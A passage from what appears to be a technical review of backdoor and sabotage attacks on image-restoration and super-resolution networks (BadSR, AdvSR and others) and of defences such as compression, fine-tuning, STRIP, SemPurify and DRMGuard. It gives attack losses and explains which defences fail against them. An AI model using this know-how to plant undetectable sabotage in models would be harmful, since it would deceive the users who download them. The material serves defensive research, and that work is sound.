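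If the attack success rate (ASR) counts every wrong label, adversarial training removed most of the damage, because an ASR of 38.6% is only about 7 points above the classifier's ordinary error rate. For MobileNetV2 classifying ESRGAN's output, the same calculation shows no effect. If the ASR counts only images that were previously classified correctly, the trigger still causes errors on more than a third of them. Publishing plain accuracy on triggered photographs would resolve the ambiguity.

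### False detections

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds and labels each box. Jiang and colleagues used a universal perturbation that makes a detector report objects that aren't there. They computed it on one version of the YOLOv3 detector and tested it on three others, using photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. The versions share a detection method but use different networks to extract image features.

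The ASR was 81% to 87% on the version with MobileNetV2, 77% to 84% with Darknet53 and 68% to 72% with EfficientNet. The attack worked best on the MobileNetV2 version, which was the most similar to the substitute with MobileNetV1. All four are YOLOv3 detectors, so these results are weak evidence of whether the pattern would fool another type of detector.

Success is even less clearly defined for detectors than for classifiers. The published goal is for the detector's output to differ from its output for the noise-free image. But the output includes the coordinates of every box, so a shift of one pixel would literally meet that goal. The researchers must have used some tolerance, but they don't report it.

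The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the detector finds the right objects and falls when it raises false alarms. On clean photographs, the backdoored denoisers changed mAP by between −3.8 and +2.6 points. All three detectors scored higher on images from the backdoored ESRGAN than on images from the clean one, so differences of two or three points probably reflect chance in training. The paper gives no mAP for triggered photographs, which would show how much damage the false alarms do.

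Adversarial training reduced the ASR to between 44.6% and 60.2% and lowered mAP by about 3.1 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the defence is weaker for detectors because detection is a more complex task and the perturbation may transfer better. This is hard to judge because the base rate is unknown. A detector that often reports a false object would have a high ASR even without an attack.

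### Classification and detection after BadSR

BadSR's poisoned high-resolution images contain features of a target picture rather than a perturbation designed for a classifier, so any effect on a downstream model is a by-product.

Guo and colleagues tested BadSR on CIFAR-10 with three classifiers. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Super-resolution network | Accuracy, clean network | Accuracy, BadSR network | ASR |
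|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 91.2% | 89.4% | 78.6% |
| RCAN | 89.5% | 86.9% | 69.8% |
| ESRGAN | 88.6% | 84.6% | 71.3% |
| SwinIR | 90.0% | 87.9% | 73.6% |
| LIIF | 89.8% | 87.3% | 74.9% |

With the other two classifiers, ViT-B and MobileNet v2, the ASR was between 66.9% and 76.4%. Guo and colleagues count any misclassification as a success, so these rates include images that the classifier would have misclassified anyway. These images account for only a small part of the ASR, because the error rate on images without the trigger was at most 16.6%. For ESRGAN and ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 84.6% without the trigger to 28.7% with it.

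Backdoored networks reduce classifiers' accuracy on clean images by more than BadSR's image quality scores would suggest. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.3 points across the fifteen combinations of network and classifier. ESRGAN lost the most, at about 4 points, or roughly a third more errors. Yet its PSNR on the DIV2K photographs had dropped by only 0.05 dB, compared with 0.18 dB for EDSR, which lost the least accuracy. Ranking the two by PSNR would therefore have put them in the wrong order. A user who ran a labelled test set through both a clean and a backdoored ESRGAN would probably notice the difference, but someone without a clean network to compare might blame the classifier.

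For detection on Pascal VOC, the ASR was between 62.4% and 70.2%, and mAP on clean images fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. An attack counts as a success if the detector fails to detect objects correctly, but the paper does not specify how many objects in a picture the detector must miss.

None of these tests passes triggered images through a clean super-resolution network. BadSR's trigger disturbs even a clean network, so it could mislead a classifier without any backdoor, especially with ESRGAN, the design the substitute model came from. A control with random grain would also help. BadSR changes a typical pixel in the HR image by about 9 levels, and if random grain of that strength caused as many errors, the target picture's features would not be the cause. The CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers enlarged or shrank them first.

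### AdvSR, an attack without a trigger

All the attacks so far require someone to put a trigger into the image. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid, 2026) considers an attacker who can publish a super-resolution network but never has access to the user's images. Its attack, AdvSR, trains the network to make a classifier mislabel one kind of object whenever it appears.

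They chose "war plane" as the source class, the one the classifier should get wrong, and "tractor trailer" as the label it should give instead. For an HR image x and the network's output x̂, training minimises

L = −log p_c(x̂) + λ · L_SR(x, x̂).

Here p_c(x̂) is the probability that the classifier assigns to label c, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For most images c is the true class, but for war planes it is "tractor trailer". If the classifier gives a restored war plane a 0.01 probability of being a tractor trailer, the first term is 4.6. At a probability of 0.9, it falls to 0.1. L_SR combines the L1 pixel loss with a comparison of deep-network features and keeps the picture close to the original. Training changes only the super-resolution network's weights, but the attacker needs a copy of the classifier to do it.

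The images came from 20 ImageNet classes, 19 of them vehicles and one strawberries, with 500 training images per class. The researchers blurred the images and halved their width and height to make the LR images. They attacked three networks, paired with a YOLOv11 classifier that distinguished either 5 or 20 classes. In this table, the value before each arrow is for the same network fine-tuned with L_SR alone:

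| Network and number of classes | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | War planes labelled "tractor trailer" | War planes mislabelled in any way | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, 5 | 26.59 → 25.99 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 4% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 98.5% → 97.0% |
| EDSR, 5 | 27.50 → 26.31 | 0.13 → 0.21 | 4% → 68% | 4% → 68% | 98.0% → 97.5% |
| SwinIR, 5 | 27.34 → 27.59 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 4% → 80% | 4% → 80% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
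| SRCNN, 20 | 26.12 → 23.44 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0% → 24% | 12% → 40% | 89.9% → 84.7% |
| EDSR, 20 | 26.85 → 20.33 | 0.13 → 0.48 | 0% → 14% | 10% → 34% | 90.1% → 87.8% |
| SwinIR, 20 | 26.05 → 20.57 | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0% → 26% | 10% → 60% | 90.3% → 85.4% |

Unlike the denoiser tests, these results include the rate for a clean network, which shows how many images were already wrong without the attack. With five classes, the attack on SwinIR was almost perfectly hidden. Its 80% rate comes from 40 of the 50 war planes in the test set, so the rate in a larger test could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

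With 20 classes, the attack was imprecise and poorly hidden. EDSR's PSNR fell by 6.5 dB, about a 4.5-fold increase in squared error, and Duba-Sullivan and colleagues describe visible artefacts and distorted colours. They suggest that a more complex classifier may be more robust, or that the two losses are harder to balance when war planes are a smaller share of the training images.

The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier report, Reid and colleagues attacked a 43-class classifier through SwinIR with a similar loss. At the point in training with the best SSIM, the classifier mislabelled 64% of war planes, 28% of them as trailer trucks, about the same as AdvSR achieved with 20 classes. At an earlier point it mislabelled 90%, but the sample picture showed severe colour distortion.

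Duba-Sullivan and colleagues call SwinIR the easiest network to attack and suggest that its richer internal features help. That fits the image quality results for five classes but not the success rates, because the much simpler SRCNN had a slightly higher one. SRCNN has only three convolutional layers, and each output pixel depends on a small neighbourhood, so its changes can't depend on recognising a whole aircraft. It probably changes local texture everywhere in a way that moves war planes across one of the classifier's decision boundaries but leaves the other four classes on the correct side. That would become harder with 20 classes, because there are more boundaries to avoid.

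The main gap in the evidence is whether AdvSR attacks transfer to other classifiers and classes. The researchers tested each AdvSR network only with the kind of classifier used to train it, and with one pair of classes. Jiang and colleagues' denoisers fooled classifiers that were not used in the attack, so they are better evidence of a threat to a user whose classifier the attacker has never seen.

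### Whether AdvSR is a backdoor

AdvSR doesn't meet the definition of a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. The pipeline fails on an unaltered photograph of a war plane. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues also present it as an alternative to backdoors.

The aircraft itself shouldn't count as a trigger, because the network treats a war plane the same way every time, and an AdvSR attacker can't switch the effect on for one photograph and off for the next. The option-pricing attack by Li and colleagues also used a trigger that could occur naturally, a narrow range of market conditions, but a trader could push the market into that range to activate the backdoor, and the same option was priced correctly outside it. If the content of an image counted as a trigger, every model deliberately made bad at one class would be backdoored, and the term would no longer distinguish models that respond to a hidden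 signal from models with a planted weakness.

AdvSR is better described as a sabotaged model than as a backdoor, but a discussion of untrusted downloads should cover both, because the attacker is in the same position as in *I2I Backdoor* and the user runs the same risk.

### What a defender should test

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes a model misbehave. AdvSR needs no such change, so the search could find nothing even though the network is harmful. It might also find an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which exists for many clean networks and would not reveal the problem with war planes. Compressing the input to remove triggers does not address the attack either, because the input contains no trigger.

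AdvSR causes errors on clean photographs, so a user can detect it by running an ordinary test of the whole pipeline and checking accuracy for each class. In the 43-class experiment by Reid and colleagues, accuracy on war planes fell from 82% to 10%, but average accuracy was still 84.6%, compared with 87.3% on the original HR images. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely would lower the average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

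The test needs few images. With a backdoored SwinIR and five classes, the classifier would mislabel about eight of ten labelled war-plane images, while a clean network would rarely lead to more than one or two errors. A user without labels could compare the classifier's predictions on the network's output with its predictions on a bicubic enlargement of the same LR image. Some disagreement is normal, but it would be suspicious if it were concentrated in one class and the predictions kept changing to the same wrong label. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

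The Oak Ridge group has since begun work on detecting AdvSR networks. Reid and colleagues planned to look for traces in image statistics and in spatial and frequency patterns. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) uses the frequency approach.

A network with a well-made backdoor would pass a class-by-class test. Jiang and colleagues' denoisers, for example, lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean photographs by at most 1.4 points, and the harmful pattern appears only when the trigger is present. A user who downloads a restoration model from an untrusted source therefore has to search for triggers as well as test class by class.

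## Classifier defences tried on image-to-image models

Finding a hidden trigger is difficult, so a simpler approach is to treat every suspect model, or every image it receives, in a way that should disable any backdoor. Jiang and colleagues tried four such treatments from classifier research on their image-to-image models. They rounded the input's pixel values, compressed the input, trained the model further on clean images, and adapted STRIP, which mixes an image with others and checks whether the output stays the same. They left out Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger class by class, because it doesn't apply directly to a model without classes.

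Most tests of classifier defences on image-to-image models come from papers that propose an attack. Researchers proposing an attack have little reason to look for the settings in which a defence works best, so a failed test doesn't show that the defence can't work.

### Rounding the pixel values

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value in an image to one of fewer levels, on the assumption that the rounding removes a faint trigger. An ordinary image stores each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Reducing the depth to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart, and a classifier can usually still recognise a dog in the result.

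Rounding pixel values to multiples of 17 doesn't fully remove even a faint trigger. If a trigger adds 3 levels, a pixel raised from 100 to 103 still rounds to 102, but one raised from 109 to 112 rounds to 119 instead of 102. Across many pixels, about 3 in 17 jump by a full step and the rest stay the same, so the average change is still 3 levels. Jiang and colleagues' optimised trigger changes values by up to 15 levels, and a 15-level change survives as a full step in about 15 of every 17 pixels.

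Rounding the input to fewer bits can also visibly degrade the output of an image-to-image model. At 4 bits, the typical error is about 5 levels per input value on the 0–255 scale, and a smooth sky breaks up into bands that a restoration network may reproduce.

Jiang and colleagues report that their attack remained effective as they lowered the bit depth. They give exact figures for a harmless use of the same mechanism, in which the target picture contains a secret message and the receiver reveals it by giving the model an image with the trigger. With the DPIR network, the revealed picture matched the message as follows:

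| Treatment of the triggered input | SSIM to the message picture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.989 |
| 6 bits | 0.988 |
| 5 bits | 0.985 |
| 4 bits | 0.981 |
| Compression to 80% | 0.985 |
| Compression to 60% | 0.972 |
| Compression to 40% | 0.942 |

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail that people barely notice. In classification, this disables a backdoor if the trigger depends on that detail and the correct label doesn't.

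For many classifier attacks, the assumption holds. In a 2026 paper on lossy compression, Li and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 images with a neural codec and then trained a ResNet18 classifier on them. The attack success rate was only 12.5% for FTrojan's frequency pattern and 44.2% for BppAttack, which hides its trigger in slightly coarser colours, but it was still 77.6% for WaNet's warp.

JPEG compression has had mixed results against backdoors in image-to-image models. Mild compression mostly disabled the faint trigger that Yu, Wang and colleagues used against learned image compression, but Jiang and colleagues' trigger survived much stronger compression, as the table shows. This is probably because the second trigger was stronger. It changed pixels by up to 15 levels, while the first typically changed them by about 1.3. The results differed even though both targets were image-to-image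 models, so neither is much evidence about such models in general.

Jiang and colleagues reject compression as a defence because it reduced clean quality more than it reduced similarity to the bug picture, their fixed target. That is a good reason for users not to rely on compression against this trigger. But the comparison favours an attacker with a fixed target, because the network produces the bug picture from its weights and doesn't need the detail from the photograph that a clean restoration does. Part of the clean loss may also come from giving compressed images to a network trained on uncompressed ones. Testing an untampered network on the same compressed images would show how much, but the paper doesn't include that test.

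An attacker who expects compression can also build the trigger out of it. Li and colleagues compressed each poisoned image according to a checkerboard, spending more bits on the white squares than on the black ones. The decompressed image looks normal, but its fine detail is sharper in some squares than in others, and the classifier learns to respond to that pattern. A user might then compress the images again. These are the ASRs on traffic signs after a second round of compression with JPEG, next to the accuracy of a simple frequency detector that had learned the same pattern:

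| Checkerboard | ASR, JPEG quality 75 | ASR, JPEG quality 50 | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 95.7% | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| 8 by 8 | 88.9% | 73.3% | 71.0% |

The coarser pattern survives compression better but is easier to detect. However, the detector needs examples of the specific pattern. One trained on the 8 by 8 board reached only 60.5% on the 2 by 2 board, where guessing would give 50%.

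All these results are for classifiers. To use the method against super-resolution, an attacker would need to control how the low-resolution files are compressed, and the network would have to learn to produce a different image in response to a slight difference in sharpness.

### Cleaning the training images instead

Guo and colleagues tested the same two treatments on training data. In BadSR, the user receives a poisoned dataset and cleans all the LR images before training on them. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the user receives a finished model and cleans each image before giving it to the model.

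The second user has a harder task because a model trained on cleaned images can learn to respond to whatever is left of the trigger, if enough is left to separate poisoned images from clean ones. A finished model has already learned to respond to one particular trigger, so changing that trigger may be enough to stop the response.

Reducing bit depth weakened BadSR on at least some networks but didn't stop it. The ASR stayed at 70% or more on all five networks, compared with 80.9% to 88.3% on DIV2K without the defence. With JPEG compression, the ASR fell gradually as the quality setting went down, with a sharp drop on ESRGAN. Guo and colleagues point out that people who train super-resolution networks avoid heavily compressed images, and conclude that BadSR is robust to JPEG.

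The drop on ESRGAN deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The trigger comes from ESRGAN's own generator, so its effect on ESRGAN may depend partly on fine detail that suits this design and that JPEG removes. The paper doesn't say whether the triggered test images were also compressed. If they weren't, the network was trained on one version of the trigger and tested on another, which could also lower the ASR.

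Guo and colleagues also write that a large fall in both ASR and PSNR would show that a defence works, but a fall in PSNR on clean images means worse output for the user.

Neither treatment changes the HR images, which contain the output that the attacker wants. *BadRefSR* doesn't report any defence tests, but its colour trigger failed on MASA-SR and still lowered PSNR on clean CUFED5 images by 2.57 dB, compared with 0.83 to 1.31 dB for the five triggers that worked. When the network can't distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones, the false HR images probably affect its ordinary output. Removing the trigger from training data can therefore prevent the backdoor but still produce a worse model, unless the user also removes the false HR images.

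### Further training on clean images

Fine-tuning as a defence means training the model further on clean images only. A classifier uses the same weights to recognise both objects and the trigger, so this extra training may gradually overwrite its response to the trigger.

The toy switch described earlier, max(0, y − 200·s) + 150·s, shows how clean training can fail to remove a backdoor. On clean images, the trigger signal s is always 0, so the numbers 200 and 150 don't affect the output and clean training never changes them. A real network is unlikely to separate the backdoor from its normal computation so completely, so clean training may disturb the backdoor by accident.

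A small disturbance can be enough to defend a classifier. If a "7" with the trigger added scores 10 for "3" and 8 for "7", reducing the first score by a quarter restores the correct label. But making the bug in an image-to-image model's output a quarter fainter leaves it plainly visible.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored networks for 50 epochs, meaning 50 passes through a clean set one tenth the size of the training set. They don't list starting values for this test, so the ones below come from their main denoising results for the same trigger and training method:

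| Network | SSIM on clean images, before → after | SSIM to the bug, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.894 → 0.895 | 0.9991 → 0.9985 |
| SCUNet | 0.875 → 0.885 | 0.9986 → 0.9980 |
| MPRNet | 0.915 → 0.916 | 0.9995 → 0.9990 |
| MIRNet | 0.906 → 0.906 | 0.9994 → 0.9994 |
| ESRGAN | 0.909 → 0.904 | 0.9992 → 0.9985 |

Fine-tuning left the backdoor practically unchanged, but the clean scores also moved by at most 0.010, which suggests that it altered the networks very little. If these are the denoising networks, as the scores indicate, the clean set contained only 40 photographs. The paper doesn't give the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights.

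These results show that gentle fine-tuning on a small clean set leaves this backdoor intact in five denoisers. A stronger test would fine-tune with larger steps, allow some loss of quality on clean images, and record whether the backdoor weakens before restoration quality does. It should also include super-resolution, where the networks learned several of the triggers less well.

Song and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from the face restoration network HiFaceGAN by pruning, which deletes neurons. The clean score held steady until they deleted about 60% of the neurons, then collapsed at 70% to 80%. Measured attack success rose at the same time, because it counts any output that is closer to a blurry face than to a good restoration, and a broken network produces many such outputs. Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to HiFaceGAN's sensitivity to pruning, so the test reveals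 little about how well the backdoor itself resists pruning.

### Mixing the input with other images

STRIP tests one image at a time while the model is in use. It blends the suspect image with many clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each mixture. A classifier's predictions normally vary across the mixtures. But if the suspect image contains a bright corner patch that forces the prediction "3", the patch remains visible in most mixtures and the prediction stays "3". Unusually stable predictions therefore indicate a trigger.

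An image-to-image model outputs no labels to compare, so Jiang and colleagues compared its output images. They mixed the suspect image with 400 clean images and used LPIPS to measure how far each output was from the output for the unmixed image. A fixed target should make the backdoor easy to detect this way, because if the trigger survives the mixing, the model returns the target image every time and the distances are close to zero.

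The distances for clean and triggered images were very similar, so STRIP couldn't separate them. Jiang and colleagues explain that mixing images destroys the trigger. If both images have equal weight, a trigger of at most 15 levels shrinks to at most 7.5 and is overlaid with the detail of a second photograph. A white patch over a grey background also loses half its contrast, but still stands out.

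They tested only the optimised trigger on the DPIR denoiser. Their patch trigger produced the bug almost perfectly in denoising and might well survive mixing, but they don't report testing this. Giving the suspect image more weight would preserve more of the trigger. It would also make clean outputs more alike, but the bug should still be distinguishable from slightly altered photographs.

Song and colleagues explain STRIP's failure differently. Their backdoored model returns a blurry version of the input face, so when STRIP blends the input with other images, the outputs vary even if the trigger survives. They tested six face restoration models with 2,000 clean images and used entropy to measure how much the outputs varied, but did not explain how they calculated it for images. On HiFaceGAN, the example they discuss, only the ISSBA trigger lowered the entropy, and only slightly.

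Some of the difference must come from the triggers rather than the blurry target, because the ISSBA attack also uses a blurry face as its target. Comparing a fixed and a blurry target with the same trigger would show how much the trigger and the target each matter.

A more basic limitation of STRIP is that it should give its clearest signal for a fixed target, such as a picture of a bug, which a person looking at the output would notice anyway. It could still protect an automated pipeline that nobody watches. With a relative target, such as a blurry face or a slightly altered photograph, a person would benefit from a warning, but the outputs vary just as they would without a backdoor, which gives STRIP no signal.

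### What cleaning costs in super-resolution

Most cleaning methods remove fine detail from the input image. A classifier can still give the right label without much of that detail, but a super-resolution model needs it.

If the user shrinks a low-resolution photo of a garden to destroy a trigger, the bars of a distant fence may average out to a flat grey. A classifier may still recognise the garden, but a super-resolution network can't reliably restore the fence because its input no longer shows the bars.

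A 4x network has to produce 16 output pixels from each input pixel. If the user first shrinks a 32 by 32 patch to 16 by 16, the network has to produce 64 from each remaining pixel. Enlarging the patch back to 32 by 32 before running the model doesn't recover the detail lost in shrinking.

Recent defences for classifiers try to avoid this cost by damaging the image and then repairing it with a neural network. Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, first compared ten ways of disturbing a trigger and found that shrinking and enlarging lowered the ASR most. Their method shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a trusted super-resolution network. If the classifier's label doesn't change, it then tries removing one band of frequencies at a time. These are averages over ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier:

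| Defence | How it treats the image | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| ShrinkPad | Shrinks and pads | 69.6% | 39.0% |
| ZIP | Blurs, then repairs with a diffusion model | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| SampDetox | Adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model | 77.9% | 29.4% |
| Lite-BD | Shrinks, then enlarges with Real-ESRGAN | 88.2% | 7.2% |

Lite-BD did less well on small clothing images, where it lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 73.4%, and on traffic signs, where it left an average ASR of 20.0%. ZIP and SampDetox hardly affected a 6 by 6 patch on CIFAR-10. Miah and Bi suggest that their diffusion models may rebuild the patch, which is a risk with any repair network that treats a trigger as part of the scene.

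Lite-BD also uses the classifier's label to determine when to stop. If no treatment changes the label, it treats the image as clean and returns the original. An image-to-image model's output changes a little after any treatment, so a user would have to decide how much change is suspicious. A switch from a bug to a photograph would be obvious, but BadSR's change of about 9 levels would be much harder to identify, because that is also the typical error of an ordinary super-resolution network on DIV2K.

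Cleaning the inputs with a trusted super-resolution network is also of limited practical use, because the defender could simply use that network in place of the suspect one. Cleaning makes sense mainly when the suspect model does something the trusted one can't, such as restoring a special kind of medical image.

### Rebuilding the image before super-resolution

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) presents a general purification method that also covers image-to-image models, and tests it on a super-resolution network as well as on classifiers. A tagging model first describes the picture with word tags and a set of internal features. The method then blurs the picture, or applies another simple transformation, to break up any trigger. Finally, a text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds the picture, using the transformed version to guide its structure and the tags and features to guide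 its content. The user doesn't need the suspect model's weights, its training data or any knowledge of the trigger, but has to trust the tagging model.

For super-resolution, the SemPurify paper planted Jiang and colleagues' backdoor in an EDSR network. It reports that SemPurify reliably removes backdoors in every kind of model tested and preserves what the picture shows. If so, cleaning the input can stop this attack, even though simple compression and rounding did not.

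Super-resolution normally has to do more than preserve what a picture shows. In one of their examples, the tags for a photograph include "clock", "church" and "spire". All three would still fit if the diffusion model invented different stonework, but the enlarged image would no longer show the real building. That might be acceptable for a holiday photograph but not for a medical scan or a satellite picture.

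The super-resolution test also used only one network design and an attack with a fixed target. Yu and colleagues chose an attack whose original trigger is a fine pattern, which blurring should weaken. A uniform colour shift would survive blurring, and the diffusion model might keep it because the blurred picture guides the reconstruction. In Jiang and colleagues' denoising tests, a colour shift made the SCUNet network return the bug almost perfectly (SSIM 0.999). A denoiser with that trigger would therefore be a harder test for SemPurify.

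## Detecting a backdoor without a list of possible targets

Cleaning every input removes detail even when the model has no backdoor, so a user may first want to check whether it has one. Trigger inversion does this by searching for a trigger. It requires the model and some clean images, but not the poisoned training data or an example of the trigger. For classifiers, the search tries each possible target in turn, which doesn't work for a model that outputs an image.

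### One search per class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for classifiers. If a classifier has a backdoor, a small change should be enough to move all images to the target class, while moving them all to any other class should take a much larger change.

For each class y_t, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that change an image x into

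x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where m is 0, the pixel keeps its colour, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. Over a set of clean images, the search minimises

ℓ( y_t, f(x′) ) + λ · |m|,

where ℓ is the classification error and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of replaced pixels. The method adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class y_t.

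It then looks for a class with an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for ten digit classes have sizes of 12, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64, 66, 67, 70 and 72. The median is 63, and the median distance from it is 3.5. A mask's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, so the smallest mask has an index of 51/5.2, or about 9.8. Wang and colleagues treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. All six of their backdoored classifiers scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. On MNIST, the recovered mask had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the attacker's white square, and was in the same corner.

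The size of a recovered trigger is an imperfect sign, however. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a reflection used as a trigger changes so many pixels that the method can recover it and still fail to flag it because it is too large. The search can also find a trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one trigger recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane.

### When the target can be any number

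Searching class by class can be slow even for classifiers. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, each class took 14.6 seconds and the whole test took 5.2 hours. A version that dropped unpromising classes early took 1.3 hours.

Trying every possible target can be feasible for gaze estimation, although Du and colleagues, who developed the DRMGuard defence for regression models, consider it infeasible when the output is continuous. A gaze direction consists of two angles, so a range of 40 by 40 degrees in steps of one degree gives 1,600 targets, which would take about 6.5 hours to try at the speed above. The comparison of trigger sizes would need changing, because a trigger that moves every output to 10 degrees also moves it close to 11, so several neighbouring targets would have small triggers.

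There are too many possible target images to enumerate. Even if each of the 49,152 values that a 4x super-resolution network outputs for a small patch could only be 0 or 255, there would be 2^49,152 possible targets.

The search can instead adjust the target along with the trigger. With a squared error, the best target for a given set of outputs is their mean, and the error that remains is their variance:

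min over y_t of (1/N) · Σᵢ ( f(x′ᵢ) − y_t )² = variance of f(x′₁), …, f(x′_N).

The target that best fits a set of outputs is their average, and the remaining mean squared error is their variance. If the changed images give outputs of 9, 10 and 11, the best target is 10 and the error is about 0.67. If they all give 10, the error is zero. Looking for an unknown fixed target is therefore the same as looking for a small change that makes the outputs for different images nearly identical. DRMGuard minimises this variance directly and uses the average output at the end of the search as its estimate of the attacker's target. In the gaze tests, this estimate was close to the real target.

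### The search in DRMGuard

DRMGuard uses a small generator network G to change each clean image, so the recovered trigger can differ from image to image, as a warp does. The search minimises

λ₁ · V + λ₂ · R + (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖₁.

V is the variance of the model's outputs, averaged over the numbers it returns. R is a term based on the angles of the model's features just before the output. The last term keeps the changes to the images small.

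The last layer of a typical regression model takes a list of features h and computes each output as

y_j = ‖w_j‖ · ‖h‖ · cos α_j + b_j,

where w_j and b_j are fixed weights and α_j is the angle between h and w_j. In a classifier, a few neurons can push one class above the rest, and argmax then hides what the other neurons contribute. A regression model has no argmax, so every feature affects the result. Du and colleagues therefore measure all the features together. R is the variance of the angles for changed images divided by their variance for clean images, averaged over the outputs.

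With the attackers' real triggers, this ratio was between 0.031 and 0.049 on gaze models and between 0.0002 and 0.080 on head-pose models. The lengths ‖h‖ were less consistent, and for one attack their variance was 2.57 times as large with the trigger as without it. The researchers explain that the angles in those models were close to 90 degrees, so the cosine was almost zero and the length hardly affected the output.

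V and R overlap, because outputs can hardly be alike unless the angles are too. The weights used for gaze estimation suggest that R has much more influence on the search. V's weight, λ₁, was 20, and R's weight, λ₂, was 800. If the model works in radians, a standard deviation of 10 degrees is a variance of about 0.03, so V contributes about 0.6 to the total. R starts near 1, so it initially contributes about 800.

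A search for identical outputs also has an easy way out. If it blots out the eyes in every photograph, even a clean gaze model can no longer tell where people are looking and may return much the same answer for all of them. This happened in an early version. The real trigger was a red square in the corner, but the search changed the eyes. DRMGuard therefore computes a sensitivity T for each pixel, from 0 to just below 1, based on how strongly the output reacts to that pixel. The model then receives

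x′ = (1 − T) · G(x) + T · x.

If the generator raises a pixel by 50 levels, the pixel changes by only 5 levels where T is 0.9 and by 45 where T is 0.1. This scaling makes it harder for the generator to destroy the eyes and easier for it to find a trigger in the background.

DRMGuard reports a backdoor if the average change is less than 3% of the summed pixel values of the brightest clean image. If that image has an average pixel value of 200, the limit is an average of 6 levels per value. The red square in the tests covered 20 by 20 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so it could change the pixel values by only about 2 levels on average.

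DRMGuard repairs a model by applying the recovered trigger to clean images, keeping their correct outputs, and fine-tuning the model on both the altered and the original images. The model learns to give the correct output despite the trigger.

### Results on gaze and head pose

Du and colleagues trained ten clean and ten backdoored models for each condition. On MPIIFaceGaze, a set of webcam photographs of 15 people, DRMGuard found all ten backdoored models for each of four attacks and wrongly flagged one clean model, an accuracy of 95%. With WaNet's warp as the trigger, the results on four datasets were:

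| Dataset | Task | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | Gaze | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| ColumbiaGaze | Gaze | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| Biwi Kinect | Head pose | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Pandora | Head pose | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 85% |

The paper doesn't explain the four false alarms on ColumbiaGaze, but a shortage of clean images may have caused them. The defender had a tenth of each dataset, about 590 images for ColumbiaGaze and 4,500 for MPIIFaceGaze. On MPIIFaceGaze, reducing the clean set from 15% to 5% of the data raised false alarms from zero to two. The researchers say this happened because a small change that works on every image is easier to find when there are fewer images.

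Ten models per group give only a rough estimate, since finding ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 70%. A larger test on MPIIFaceGaze detected 29 of 30 backdoored models and also flagged 5 of 30 clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 models on a download site had such a backdoor, the test would flag nearly all ten, along with about 165 clean models. A flag would therefore justify investigating a model but would not prove an attack.

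DRMGuard also reached 95% on models with two backdoors that had different triggers and targets. It classified all 20 ResNet34 models correctly but missed three of ten backdoors in MobileNetV1. The variance search, run without the angle term on CIFAR-10 classifiers, found seven of ten backdoored models and raised no false alarms, so it can work on classifiers without checking each class in turn.

### Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE as rivals

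*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which was designed for triggers that change the whole image, such as warps and photo filters. It assumes that a small group of neurons takes nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. It searches for those neurons and for an image change that activates them, repeating the search for pairs of source and target classes. On classifiers, it was 93% accurate on average.

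Du and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE to regression by letting both searches adjust the target. They compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model needs a smaller change than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results on MPIIFaceGaze:

| Method | BadNets | Input-aware trigger | WaNet | Clean Label | All four together |
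|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMGuard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FeatureRE | 0.730 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.545 | 0.599 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.940 | 0.005 | 0.379 |

An AUC of 1.000 means that some threshold would have separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly, so the false alarm on MPIIFaceGaze came from where the 3% limit was set. Neural Cleanse's AUC of 0.005 means that it ranked the two groups almost perfectly in reverse. Its search needed larger changes for nearly all the backdoored models than for the clean ones, so it was probably finding something other than the planted trigger.

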